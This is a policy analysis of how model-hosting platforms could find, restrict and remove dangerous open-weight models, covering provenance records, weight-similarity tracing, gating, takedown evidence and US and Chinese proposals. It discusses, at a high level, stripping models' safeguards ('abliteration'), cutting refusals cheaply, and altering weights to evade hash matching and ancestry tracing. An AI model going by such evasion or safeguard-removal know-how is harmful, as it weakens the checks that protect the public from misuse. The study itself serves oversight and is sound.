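Opening an account on either site takes little more than an email address, and neither company normally checks who the person is. A platform could ask for an identity document, or for confirmation from an employer, before someone publishes a model. This would mainly help enforcement, because an uploader who lost an account could not easily return under a new name. It would also burden people who publish anonymously for good reasons. Individuals with no stated affiliation made the models that drew about a third of recent downloads on Hugging Face, so a strict rule could drive away many useful contributors. An identity check would also reveal nothing about the file, so someone willing to put their name to an "uncensored" model would pass.

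*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper, proposes digitally signing AI models with Sigstore, a system used for open-source software. Users could then check that a file came from the developer it names and that nobody had changed it since it was signed. This would expose impostors who copy a well-known developer's page, but a model without safeguards could still carry a valid signature.

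#### Declared origin

Nobody verifies what uploaders enter in Hugging Face's base-model field, and many leave it empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found the field filled in for 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million models. Some of the others aren't derived from another model, so the figure doesn't show how many derivatives lack an entry.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, measured how often models on the site correctly list their parent model. They sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models, and two experienced developers traced the origin of each. Of the 177 models that listed a parent, 172 did so correctly. Another 79 were derivatives that listed none, so correct entries covered 172 of 251 derivatives, or 68.5 per cent. At least among popular models, missing entries are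 much more common than false ones.

A platform could make the field compulsory. Chen and colleagues also recommend requiring a content hash of the base model, which would identify the exact version the uploader meant but not show whether the new model came from it. Some of the errors occur because Hugging Face's form has no category for a model that has only been converted to another format. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes automatically recovering missing information from the configuration file that accompanies the weights. This would work better for careless uploaders than for dishonest ones, who can edit the file.

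#### Risk documents

A platform could also refuse to publish a model until its uploader had described the risks. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 working models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and found that developers had documented risks for only 2.2 per cent and an evaluation for 15.9 per cent.

Documentation is better for popular models, but still poor. Chen and colleagues checked their 378 models for a licence, performance results, a prompt template, training data and parentage, and 363 of them (96 per cent) had at least one of these missing or wrong. The most common gap was performance results, which 83 per cent of the sample omitted. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly applies the 96 per cent to all 1.82 million models the study mapped. The figure is also weak evidence of danger, since none of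 the five items is a safety test.

Chae and colleagues found safety-related terms on the pages of 75.2 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models. Many of these pages only warn that a model may produce harmful content, without reporting how anyone tested it. The researchers propose a standard "safety card" covering the models from which a model was derived, the source of its safety training and its safety test results.

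Software can easily check that such a card exists. Checking that it is accurate is much harder, particularly on a site that gained 27,311 models a week in the spring of 2025. The requirement would also be a greater burden for a hobbyist than for a company with a safety team. It might still be reasonable for the largest models, whose developers should have done the tests anyway. But someone uploading a model with its safeguards removed could fill in the card honestly, and the platform would then have to decide what to do about the model.

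### Storage

After removing a model, a platform can stop people from uploading the same file again. GitHub and Hugging Face already use content hashes to manage large files, so they could keep a list of the hashes of removed models and reject any upload that matches. This would require almost no resources and would practically never block the wrong file. Neither company has publicly described such a list for dangerous models.

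Hash matching doesn't detect derivatives, because changing even one weight gives the file an unrelated hash, which doesn't indicate how similar the two files are. Quantization and full fine-tuning change almost every stored number, and an adapter contains none of the base model's weights.

A platform could catch some altered models by hashing each table of weights separately. A model consists of many such tables, and the usual method of "abliteration" alters only some of them, so the rest would still match the original. But converting the altered model to a lower precision, which people do routinely, would hide the match.

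#### Tracing ancestry from the weights

To recognise derivatives, researchers compare the numbers themselves. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model. One common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights, *x* and *y*:

similarity = (*x* · *y*) ÷ (|*x*| × |*y*|)

The top line multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results. The bottom line corrects for the lists' size. The answer is 1 if the lists are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

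*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turns this and three related measures into a working tool. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads samples totalling 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary laptop. It reads the same positions in every model of the same shape, so the samples are comparable. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, whereas a hash would have shown only that the models in each pair were different.

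The tool can also work out the recipe of a merged model. If somebody merges models *x*₁ and *x*₂ in unknown proportions, the result *y* is approximately:

*y* ≈ *a* × *x*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *x*₂

The tool searches for the value of *a* that best fits the samples. The tool's estimates came within 0.011 of the true proportions for one merge whose maker had published the recipe.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models with well-documented origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, with no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. This is a good result, but the test was small. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.8 per cent, 107 comparisons would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. On a site with 3 million models, that rate would mean 84,000 false alarms even if the tool made only one comparison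 per model.

Because false accusations can do real damage, Bin Adil and Aamir set strict thresholds, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is mixed. In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in their weights. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the allegation, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat the work.

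High similarity between two models doesn't show which came first, so *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats finding a model's family and establishing the order of descent as separate problems. On a hosting platform, upload dates would often show the order, though a developer may publish a parent model after its child.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a more serious gap because it can pass on an ability without passing on any weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, separated fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from both independent and distilled models without error in their benchmarks. Excluding distilled models is correct for a test of ancestry, but a platform worried about a dangerous ability would want to know about them too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) instead compares the probability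 each model assigns to a given answer. It needs no access to the weights, so it also works on models that companies offer only as a paid service.

A platform could trace the ancestry of its new models with six ordinary computers, since checking 27,311 models a week at two minutes each would take about 910 hours of computing. The reference collection would need constant updating, because *modelDNA* covers only 37 base models, and people who want to disguise a model's weights can defeat some of the measures used for tracing. Still, a platform that had withdrawn a base model could use tracing to find many of the derivatives whose uploaders had not declared their origin.

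A platform would have to record which models derive from which before removing any of them. Chen and colleagues found that users deleted an average of 127 base models a week, which left 528 derivatives without a traceable origin. The longest chain of derivatives they found had 40 steps, so deleting one model in the middle can hide the origin of many later ones.

#### Capability tests

Even perfect ancestry records would not show what a model can do. The platform would have to run the model on a set of test questions, and neither company does this routinely for dangerous abilities, partly because of the expense. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* analysed only the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, because fetching and examining such large files took too much computing. It looked for malicious code, which is easier to test for than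 skill at hacking or biology.

Safety test results for a base model do not carry over reliably to its derivatives, so testing only base models would cost less but could miss changes in safety. Chen and colleagues ran 520 harmful requests on popular models and their derivatives. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the change in the share of requests that got past a model's safeguards ranged from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 36. Adapters changed this share much less. Merged models tended to resemble either their safest or their least safe parent.

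#### How many flags would be right?

Suppose that a platform hosts 3 million models and wants to find 6,500 of them, roughly the number on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Suppose also that its detector finds 95 per cent of these models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 6,175 | 325 | 6,500 |
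| Other models | 29,935 | 2,963,565 | 2,993,500 |
| All models | 36,110 | 2,963,890 | 3,000,000 |

Only 6,175 of the 36,110 flags, or 17 per cent, are correct. The detector is accurate, but other models outnumber the targets by about 460 to one, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A platform that removed every flagged model would take down nearly five non-target models for every target.

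People would therefore have to review the flags, which a company of Hugging Face's size could pay for. If each flag took half an hour, reviewing those in the existing collection would take about 18,000 hours, or eleven people working for a year. The 27,311 new uploads each week would add about 330 flags, enough work for four people.

A reviewer can read a model's page and try some prompts in half an hour, but that isn't long enough to find out whether the model can design an attack on a computer network. If each flag took an expert two days to check, clearing the backlog would take about 340 people a full year of work.

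Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of correct flags to 67 per cent. Alternatively, the platform could reduce the number of flags by checking only models with at least 200 downloads. Hugging Face has about 426,000 of these, which would produce about 5,100 flags at the original rates. But the platform would then miss new models in their first days online, when a quick decision would do the most good.

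### Discovery

A platform can leave a model online but make it harder to find, as Hugging Face already does with some models that users report. The company could go further by labelling models whose safeguards have been removed and leaving them out of its default search results and trending lists. These measures would be inexpensive, easy to reverse and less drastic than removal.

A platform can also use rankings to reward good practice. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024, ranked language models by their scores on standard tests. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 of these models and found that those with higher scores were less likely to have documentation of their risks. Hugging Face could have required a section on risks for entry. Many developers would probably have written one, because they compete hard for a high rank, though some would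 have written as little as possible.

Making a model less visible affects only people who are browsing. Programs fetch a model by name, and someone who has a link from a forum doesn't need the search page. A label such as "uncensored" can even attract users, because some of them search for that word. No study has measured how many downloads a platform could prevent by changing its ranking.

### Download

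Hugging Face already lets uploaders choose whether to gate a model. The platform could make gating mandatory for certain models, or require users seeking access to provide more than a username and an email address. It could also check a user's identity once and let many developers rely on the result, which would spare users and developers repeated applications.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence of the problems gating causes users. They read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Of the 331 threads on general language models, 69 were about getting permission, more than on any other topic, and most of these concerned Meta's Llama models. One user received a refusal without a reason and wondered whether the cause was their name or the description "independent researcher". Others had waited three or four days. The threads show that unexplained decisions cause resentment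 and that manual approval can hold up work, but not how often gating goes wrong, because people who got access without trouble had little reason to post.

Manual approval also doesn't scale to the most popular models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Many of these must be automated or repeated, but even if only 1 per cent led to an application, reviewing 30,000 applications at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 people.

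Location limits are easier to automate. A site can estimate a visitor's country from their IP address and refuse the download, as GitHub already does with some material. Such limits suit a model that is illegal in one country but legal in others. They are a poor defence against dangerous models because they are easy to get around and block everyone else in the area, including researchers with good reasons for access.

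None of these checks stops an approved user from passing the file on. A gate on a base model also doesn't extend automatically to its derivatives. If Meta approves a user who then publishes a compressed copy without a gate, other people can download that copy without Meta's approval. A platform that traced which models derive from which could apply a base model's conditions to its derivatives, at least on its own site.

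#### Managed access to biological models

The best argument for checking who downloads a model is the risk of bioterrorism. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy, argues that the main obstacle for would-be bioterrorists has been a lack of technical knowledge. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, it used the wrong strain. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log suspicious questions and refuse to answer them, but it can't do either once someone has the weights.

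A developer can offer different levels of access instead of choosing between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes this for advanced models in general, with openness depending on how well the developer has demonstrated safety. For a model that designs proteins, the public might use a website with limited functions, while researchers could get the weights after proving their identity and their institution's approval. The developer might withhold the most dangerous version from everyone. Biologists are used to similar checks, because many companies that make DNA to order screen their customers.

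A developer can publish a model's code on a public platform and still decide who gets the weights. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. In November 2024 it published the code on GitHub but not the weights. Academic researchers can apply for the weights for non-commercial work, and others can use the model on a free website with a daily limit.

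This case is weak evidence that such checks improve safety. Google's parent company also owns a drug-discovery business, Isomorphic Labs, so it had a commercial reason for the restriction. The same month, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy whose weights anyone can download. Restricting one model does little if an equivalent is freely available, so managed access makes most sense for abilities that few developers can reproduce.

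Filtering the training data might make a gate unnecessary. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous topics by removing biological material from its training data, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A model that never learned the material is also harder to misuse after someone has passed it on. Filtering works for a general language model, but a specialised biological model needs much of that data to be useful.

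### After download

A platform can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and Casper and colleagues note that no reliable method exists for stopping them from using and sharing their copies. It can still warn them about problems with the model. The uploader of a gated model has each user's name and email address and could write to them. People can download an ungated model without an account, so the platform may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face could instead have its programming library display a warning when someone loads a withdrawn model, but only people using the library with an internet connection would see it.

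Notices work best for users who want to avoid harm, such as a company that has built a product on a model with a hidden flaw. The present system is weak even for these users. Hugging Face has a field where a developer can point to a newer version of a model. Chen and colleagues found substantive updates to 145,445 models over 17 weeks, but only 1,899 repositories that used the field.

Download logs could help the police after a crime. If investigators knew which model a criminal had used, the platform might be able to tell them which accounts had downloaded it. The list would be short for an obscure adapter but too long to be useful for a model with millions of downloads. Detailed logs would also show what researchers and companies are working on. That information would interest competitors, and the July 2026 break-in showed that intruders might be able to steal it.

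Alerting developers would be simpler. When a platform's staff found a derivative with its safeguards removed, they could tell the developer of the original model, who might have a claim under the licence or might train the next version differently. Developers can currently see the derivatives that name their model as a parent, but they have to find the rest themselves.

### What voluntary guidance asks of hosts

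The main US guidance on misuse gives these tasks to developers and involves hosts only indirectly. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, advises developers to watch hosting platforms for misuse of their models and to ask "distribution channels", which include open-source repositories, to monitor for misuse and share what they find. The draft suggests scanning with cheap automated methods before people check the results, much as in the example above. It doesn't cover what a host should do if the developer never asks or is anonymous.

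The draft also covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. That leaves out image adapters and many specialised biological models, including some that a host would most want to check. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. It has apparently not issued a final version.

In 2024, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published guidance on open models that addressed hosts more directly and drew on a workshop with GitHub. According to the comparison by Casper and colleagues, the guidance covers enforcing use policies, reporting incidents, monitoring for misuse, releasing models in stages and tracing their origins. It does not seem to have been revised since. Both documents are voluntary, so platforms face no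 penalty for ignoring them.

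## Would removal from the platforms stop a model from spreading?

If Hugging Face removed a model, the copies people had already downloaded would keep working. Removal could still greatly reduce how many people get the model later.

Sceptics of removal argue that copies would survive it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

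In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng and disagrees. He argues that anyone who wanted a banned model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. In his view, a ban would leave the model available only through illicit channels, which most companies and users would not use.

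Peng and MacCarthy can both be right, because Peng is concerned with whether any copy survives and MacCarthy with how many people obtain one. A single hard drive is enough to preserve a copy. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can stop the use of existing copies, but they also write that ending service can make a model much less accessible. MacCarthy overstates his case when he writes that bad actors would "have to" use these companies, because people can also pass files directly to one another.

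### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole set on BitTorrent, a system in which users send each other pieces of a file without a central host. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, people promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

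On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice naming one repository for downloading LLaMA. Other users had copied it to their own accounts, and after reviewing a sample, Meta's agent stated that most of the copies infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 linked repositories. Delangue, of Hugging Face, shared GitHub's message about a takedown and cautioned people against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Neither GitHub nor Hugging Face could remove the copies on BitTorrent.

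The weights are still easy to get. Hugging Face's *llama-7b*, a repository with the smallest of the models, had 193,615 downloads in one month, and users had published 590 adapters for it. Meta seems to have stopped trying to remove the weights, which weakens the common claim that LLaMA proves removal is futile. The repository isn't hidden, and its uploader asks people to use it only if Meta has approved them and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its terms, which left little reason to pursue copies of an older and weaker model. The original weights survived a few weeks of takedown notices, but nobody measured how many downloads those notices prevented or tested what years of enforcement would have done.

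### China's block on Hugging Face

China has blocked all of Hugging Face for about three years, a longer test of how much people depend on it. Measurements reported by Rest of World (2024) date the first block to 7 May 2023. Access soon returned but had failed again by 12 September. Hugging Face acknowledged the problem in October (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

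The block affected some users much more than others. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, by L-Squared, explained that researchers at companies and universities tended to have legal access to a virtual private network (VPN), which keeps the censor from seeing what site a user is visiting. Beginners and independent programmers often had no reliable VPN, and some who did were afraid to use it after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer for using one. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) reports that VPNs have since become harder for ordinary people in China to get.

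Many users didn't need a VPN for long, because domestic alternatives grew. Mirrors inside China copied Hugging Face's public files, and Alibaba's ModelScope expanded quickly:

| | Models on ModelScope | Users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Over 1,000 | 2 million |
| June 2025 | 70,000 | 16 million |
| March 2026 | 170,000 | 25 million |

The first row comes from L-Squared and the others from GMT8 Press's *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). ModelScope's own report, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026), gives the same totals for 2026. All the figures come originally from Alibaba or ModelScope. The block was only one cause of the growth, since ModelScope also gives its users free computing time.

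The block did not hold back China's model developers either. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that their lead over American developers in total downloads of the main open language models had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. These downloads came from all over the world, so they are weak evidence of access inside China, but developers who had lost easy access to Hugging Face evidently still got what they needed.

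China's experience is good evidence that a large country can replace a host. It is weaker evidence about whether removal would stop a dangerous model from spreading, because the Chinese government allowed most of the same models to circulate on domestic sites. If ModelScope had also been ordered to remove a model, its users would have had no other site of that size to turn to. Smaller countries might provide a better test. Voidly (2026), a site that measures censorship, lists 16 countries that block Hugging Face, and few of them have a site comparable to ModelScope. But no one appears to have studied how the blocks affected model use there.

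### Models removed from Civitai

The best evidence on removing particular models comes from Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily". Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been collecting data from the site, found that it deleted at least 50,000 models. The 5,000 or so that users had copied to Hugging Face by July were about a tenth of these:

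5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had earlier counted 33,804 adapters of real people on Civitai, which would make the share about 15 per cent. On either figure, most of the deleted models had not reappeared on Hugging Face two months later. But the volunteers were still uploading, and some models may have gone to other sites. The volunteers probably also saved the most popular models first, so a tenth of the models could account for much more than a tenth of the demand.

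The copies were much harder to find than the originals. 404 Media reported that they had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find the model of her. Users had to know about a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new location. The few hundred people in the volunteers' chat group knew about the website, but someone who had only heard that such models existed probably didn't.

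Hiding the copies from casual users also hid them from moderators. But Wagner and Cetinic's list included the content hash of each deleted model, so Hugging Face could have found every unaltered copy at once by comparing those hashes with its own files. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

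Civitai had also made its own removals less effective. Gorwa and Veale report that it once advertised a feature called Vault, which let users keep access to models deleted from the site. Before the 2025 ban took effect, Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time", which the volunteers used to copy as much as they could.

#### Copying as routine

Much of the copying between hosts is not a response to a ban. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, traced models listed on three sites back to 13 others. Some sites copy each other's models to enlarge their collections. Developers also link to copies of their models on other sites to give users another way to get them, and 12.3 per cent of these links led to Hugging Face. Hugging Face therefore serves partly as a backup for models that other sites might remove.

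Much of the copying of language models happens within Hugging Face itself. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories there connected with models whose safeguards had been removed, including merges, datasets and redistributed copies. The study treats redistribution as the main reason these models persist. Conversions uploaded by other people stay online even if the first uploader deletes the source. But unlike copies on BitTorrent, these repositories are all on Hugging Face's servers, so the company could remove most of them together if it traced which models they came from.

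### Evidence from piracy

No published study seems to have measured how removing a model changes the number of people who use it. The closest measurements come from online piracy, where copyright owners have tried for decades to suppress files that are easy to copy.

Kamachee and colleagues use research on piracy to dispute what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's precautions are pointless once another has released a similar model. They cite Smith, who concluded in 2023 that removing pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, and Danaher, who found that people bought more legally when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. The pirated files were still available in both cases, but many people didn't bother to look for them. Kamachee and colleagues expect that making models harder to find would be especially useful against sexual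 deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

Danaher and other economists also studied the effects of British court orders requiring internet providers to block piracy sites. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, because its users moved to other piracy sites. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, the use of paid legal services rose by roughly a tenth among people who had visited the blocked sites. If people who download models respond similarly, removal by several hosts at once would limit a model's spread much more than removal by Hugging Face alone, which would mostly move users elsewhere.

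These studies measured legal purchases, so a rise of 11 to 14 per cent doesn't mean that 11 to 14 per cent of pirates gave up. The comparison with models is also imperfect, because film fans face the obstacle each time they look for a new film, whereas someone who wants a model may need to find it only once. Film fans can also pay for a legal copy. A person who wants an "uncensored" chatbot out of curiosity may settle for an ordinary one, but someone who wants to make fake nudes of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Piracy is therefore a fair guide to casual users who have an acceptable alternative, but a poor guide to people who badly need one particular file.

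Some evidence from AI suggests that inconvenience deters users. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2 of the model. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual derivatives of version 1 on Civitai and only 186 of version 2. Very few people trained the missing ability back in, although anyone could have. Some users may also have avoided version 2 for unrelated reasons. People kept making sexual images with version 1, and later with SDXL, a successor that apparently lacked the filter and had 19,015 such derivatives. As with AlphaFold 3, the restriction mattered less because people had an alternative.

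### Fewer downloads and less harm

Suppose 10,000 people would download a model if it stayed online, of whom 9,900 are casual users and 100 are determined to get it. Removal would deter 80 per cent of the casual users and 10 per cent of the determined ones. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Would download | Deterred by removal | Still download |
|---|---|---|---|
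| Casual | 9,900 | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Determined | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,930 | 2,070 |

After removal, downloads fall by 79 per cent, but the number of determined users falls by only 10 per cent. Supporters of removal could cite the first figure and sceptics the second.

The first figure matters more for harms that many people each add to, such as fake nudes, harassment and simple scams. If every user did the same amount of damage, total damage would also fall by 79 per cent. In practice the heaviest users do much more of it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted, with rewards, between October 2023 and January 2025. A fifth of the requesters made about half of the requests, and requests for images of real people were more concentrated still. Suppose, then, that each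 casual user in the example makes one abusive image and each determined user makes 50:

before removal: 9,900 × 1 + 100 × 50 = 14,900 images

after removal: 1,980 × 1 + 90 × 50 = 6,480 images

The number of images falls by about 57 per cent. This is well short of 79 per cent, but the difference is considerable for the people in the other 8,420 images.

The second figure matters more when one success is enough for a catastrophe, as with an engineered pathogen. If each determined user independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* users succeeds is:

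1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 1,000, removal lowers this chance from 9.5 to 8.6 per cent. If *p* is one in 20, removal lowers it only from 99.4 to 99.0 per cent. Removal is therefore a weak defence against the most serious risks if the attackers are persistent. It would help more if some would-be attackers were less committed, or if casual users sometimes became attackers because the model was easy to get.

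The example also leaves out sharing between users. Any of the 90 determined users who still get the model could upload it again under another name, and casual users could then find it. The 80 per cent figure would hold only if platforms kept removing new copies.

### What changes the answer

#### Size and hardware

Removal should work better for very large models. A 100 MB adapter takes eight seconds to download at 100 megabits per second, and anyone can keep a copy. A 1-trillion-parameter model is 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight, and would take about 11 hours to download at that speed. Fewer volunteers would store and share such a file, and many people who started the download would not finish it.

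Running the larger model is a greater obstacle. Its weights alone would fill the memory of at least seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that companies running models themselves also have to pay for electricity, networking and maintenance, so doing this is generally economical only with heavy, sustained use. Most individuals would have to rent the hardware or use somebody else's service. Governments and well-funded criminal groups would not have to, so the model's size is less of an obstacle for them.

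#### Cloud services

Cloud companies are a second point of control, because many people use large open-weight models only on a provider's servers. If the provider withdraws a model, all those customers lose it at once, whereas a hosting platform can only prevent new downloads.

Customers who rent a machine and bring their own copy of the weights are harder to control. Cloud providers don't normally inspect what customers run, and would find it difficult to recognise a model that had been renamed and altered. They can check who their customers are, which Tom's Hardware points out would also make it harder for a company to evade a ban through a subsidiary. Cloud controls don't affect models small enough to run on a home computer, which include most of the image adapters people use for deepfakes.

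#### Speed

If half of the 10,000 people in the example had already downloaded the model, removing it would reduce total downloads by about 40 per cent instead of 79. The determined users would probably be among the first to download it, so removal might not deter any of them.

Past removals have been too slow to stop models from spreading. Meta's notice to GitHub came more than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, and Civitai announced its ban before enforcing it. To act within hours, a platform would have to recognise the model at upload, and on such a large site, detection would produce many false alarms. A platform could instead hold each new model until someone had checked it, but this would delay harmless models too.

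#### Hosts outside US reach

An order from a US court or agency would bind GitHub and Hugging Face, but not a Chinese company that serves users from China. ModelScope could therefore keep offering the files, and people in the United States could download them unless internet providers blocked the site. MacCarthy considers foreign services and customers the real gap in enforcement, and proposes closing it through agreements with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. US and Chinese police already cooperate against networks that trade in child sexual abuse material.

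American businesses would be the easiest users to influence. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials thought in July 2026 that purchasing rules, the threat of trade restrictions and public pressure might persuade companies to drop Chinese models without a formal ban. Peng's objection is strongest here, because the first users to comply would mostly be those least likely to do harm.

The effect of an American removal order would therefore depend on what foreign hosts and the model's developer wanted. If a company had published weights by accident, or if an adapter were illegal almost everywhere, other hosts would have good reason to delete their copies too. But a Chinese developer that still wanted people to use its model could keep publishing the weights at home and release an improved version a few months later.

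## What mandates have been proposed, and should the platforms have one?

The United States does not ban platforms from hosting Chinese models, but the Trump administration has considered a near-ban. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the White House discussed an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Of the known federal proposals, this came closest to a regulatory mandate for hosts.

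It is unclear whether "host" in the draft meant offering weights for download or running a model on a server. For a download site, the condition would have amounted to a ban, because nobody can guarantee that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has no hidden flaw, and Hugging Face could not cover the losses of every company that downloads one.

The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025, and circulated draft rules on Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Officials who thought regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans. Hugging Face still hosts models from Z.ai, which is already on the Entity List, so Axios goes too far in describing a designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, calls using export controls against what Americans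 obtain from abroad a "puzzling idea".

The plans resurfaced after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the best American models on several tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes what followed. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot had already denied doing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". On 27 July Moonshot published the full weights on Hugging Face.

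By early December, none of this had led to a restriction on hosts. The White House framework for testing advanced models, finished in the summer, expressly exempts open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In November, officials were discussing a milder idea that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

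### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

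The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building an American alternative, and creating a standard for recording where models come from. These measures are aimed at the people who buy and use the models, and would not require Hugging Face to take anything down.

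These proposals would still make the platforms' records more important. According to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised it. A Senate defence bill would go further than the report by barring the Defense Department from using derivatives of listed Chinese models as well as the originals. Derivatives include models made by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). To comply, a contractor would have to know which models a model was derived from, but about a third of the popular derivatives on Hugging Face don't correctly name their parent.

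The chairmen's best evidence of danger is a set of tests in which Z.ai's newest open-weight model built complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny adds that testers cut the model's refusals from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. This evidence has little to do with China, because an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal. A rule based on nationality would not cover the American model.

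### China's draft export controls

China is considering controls on developers that send models abroad. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it doesn't cover foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface.

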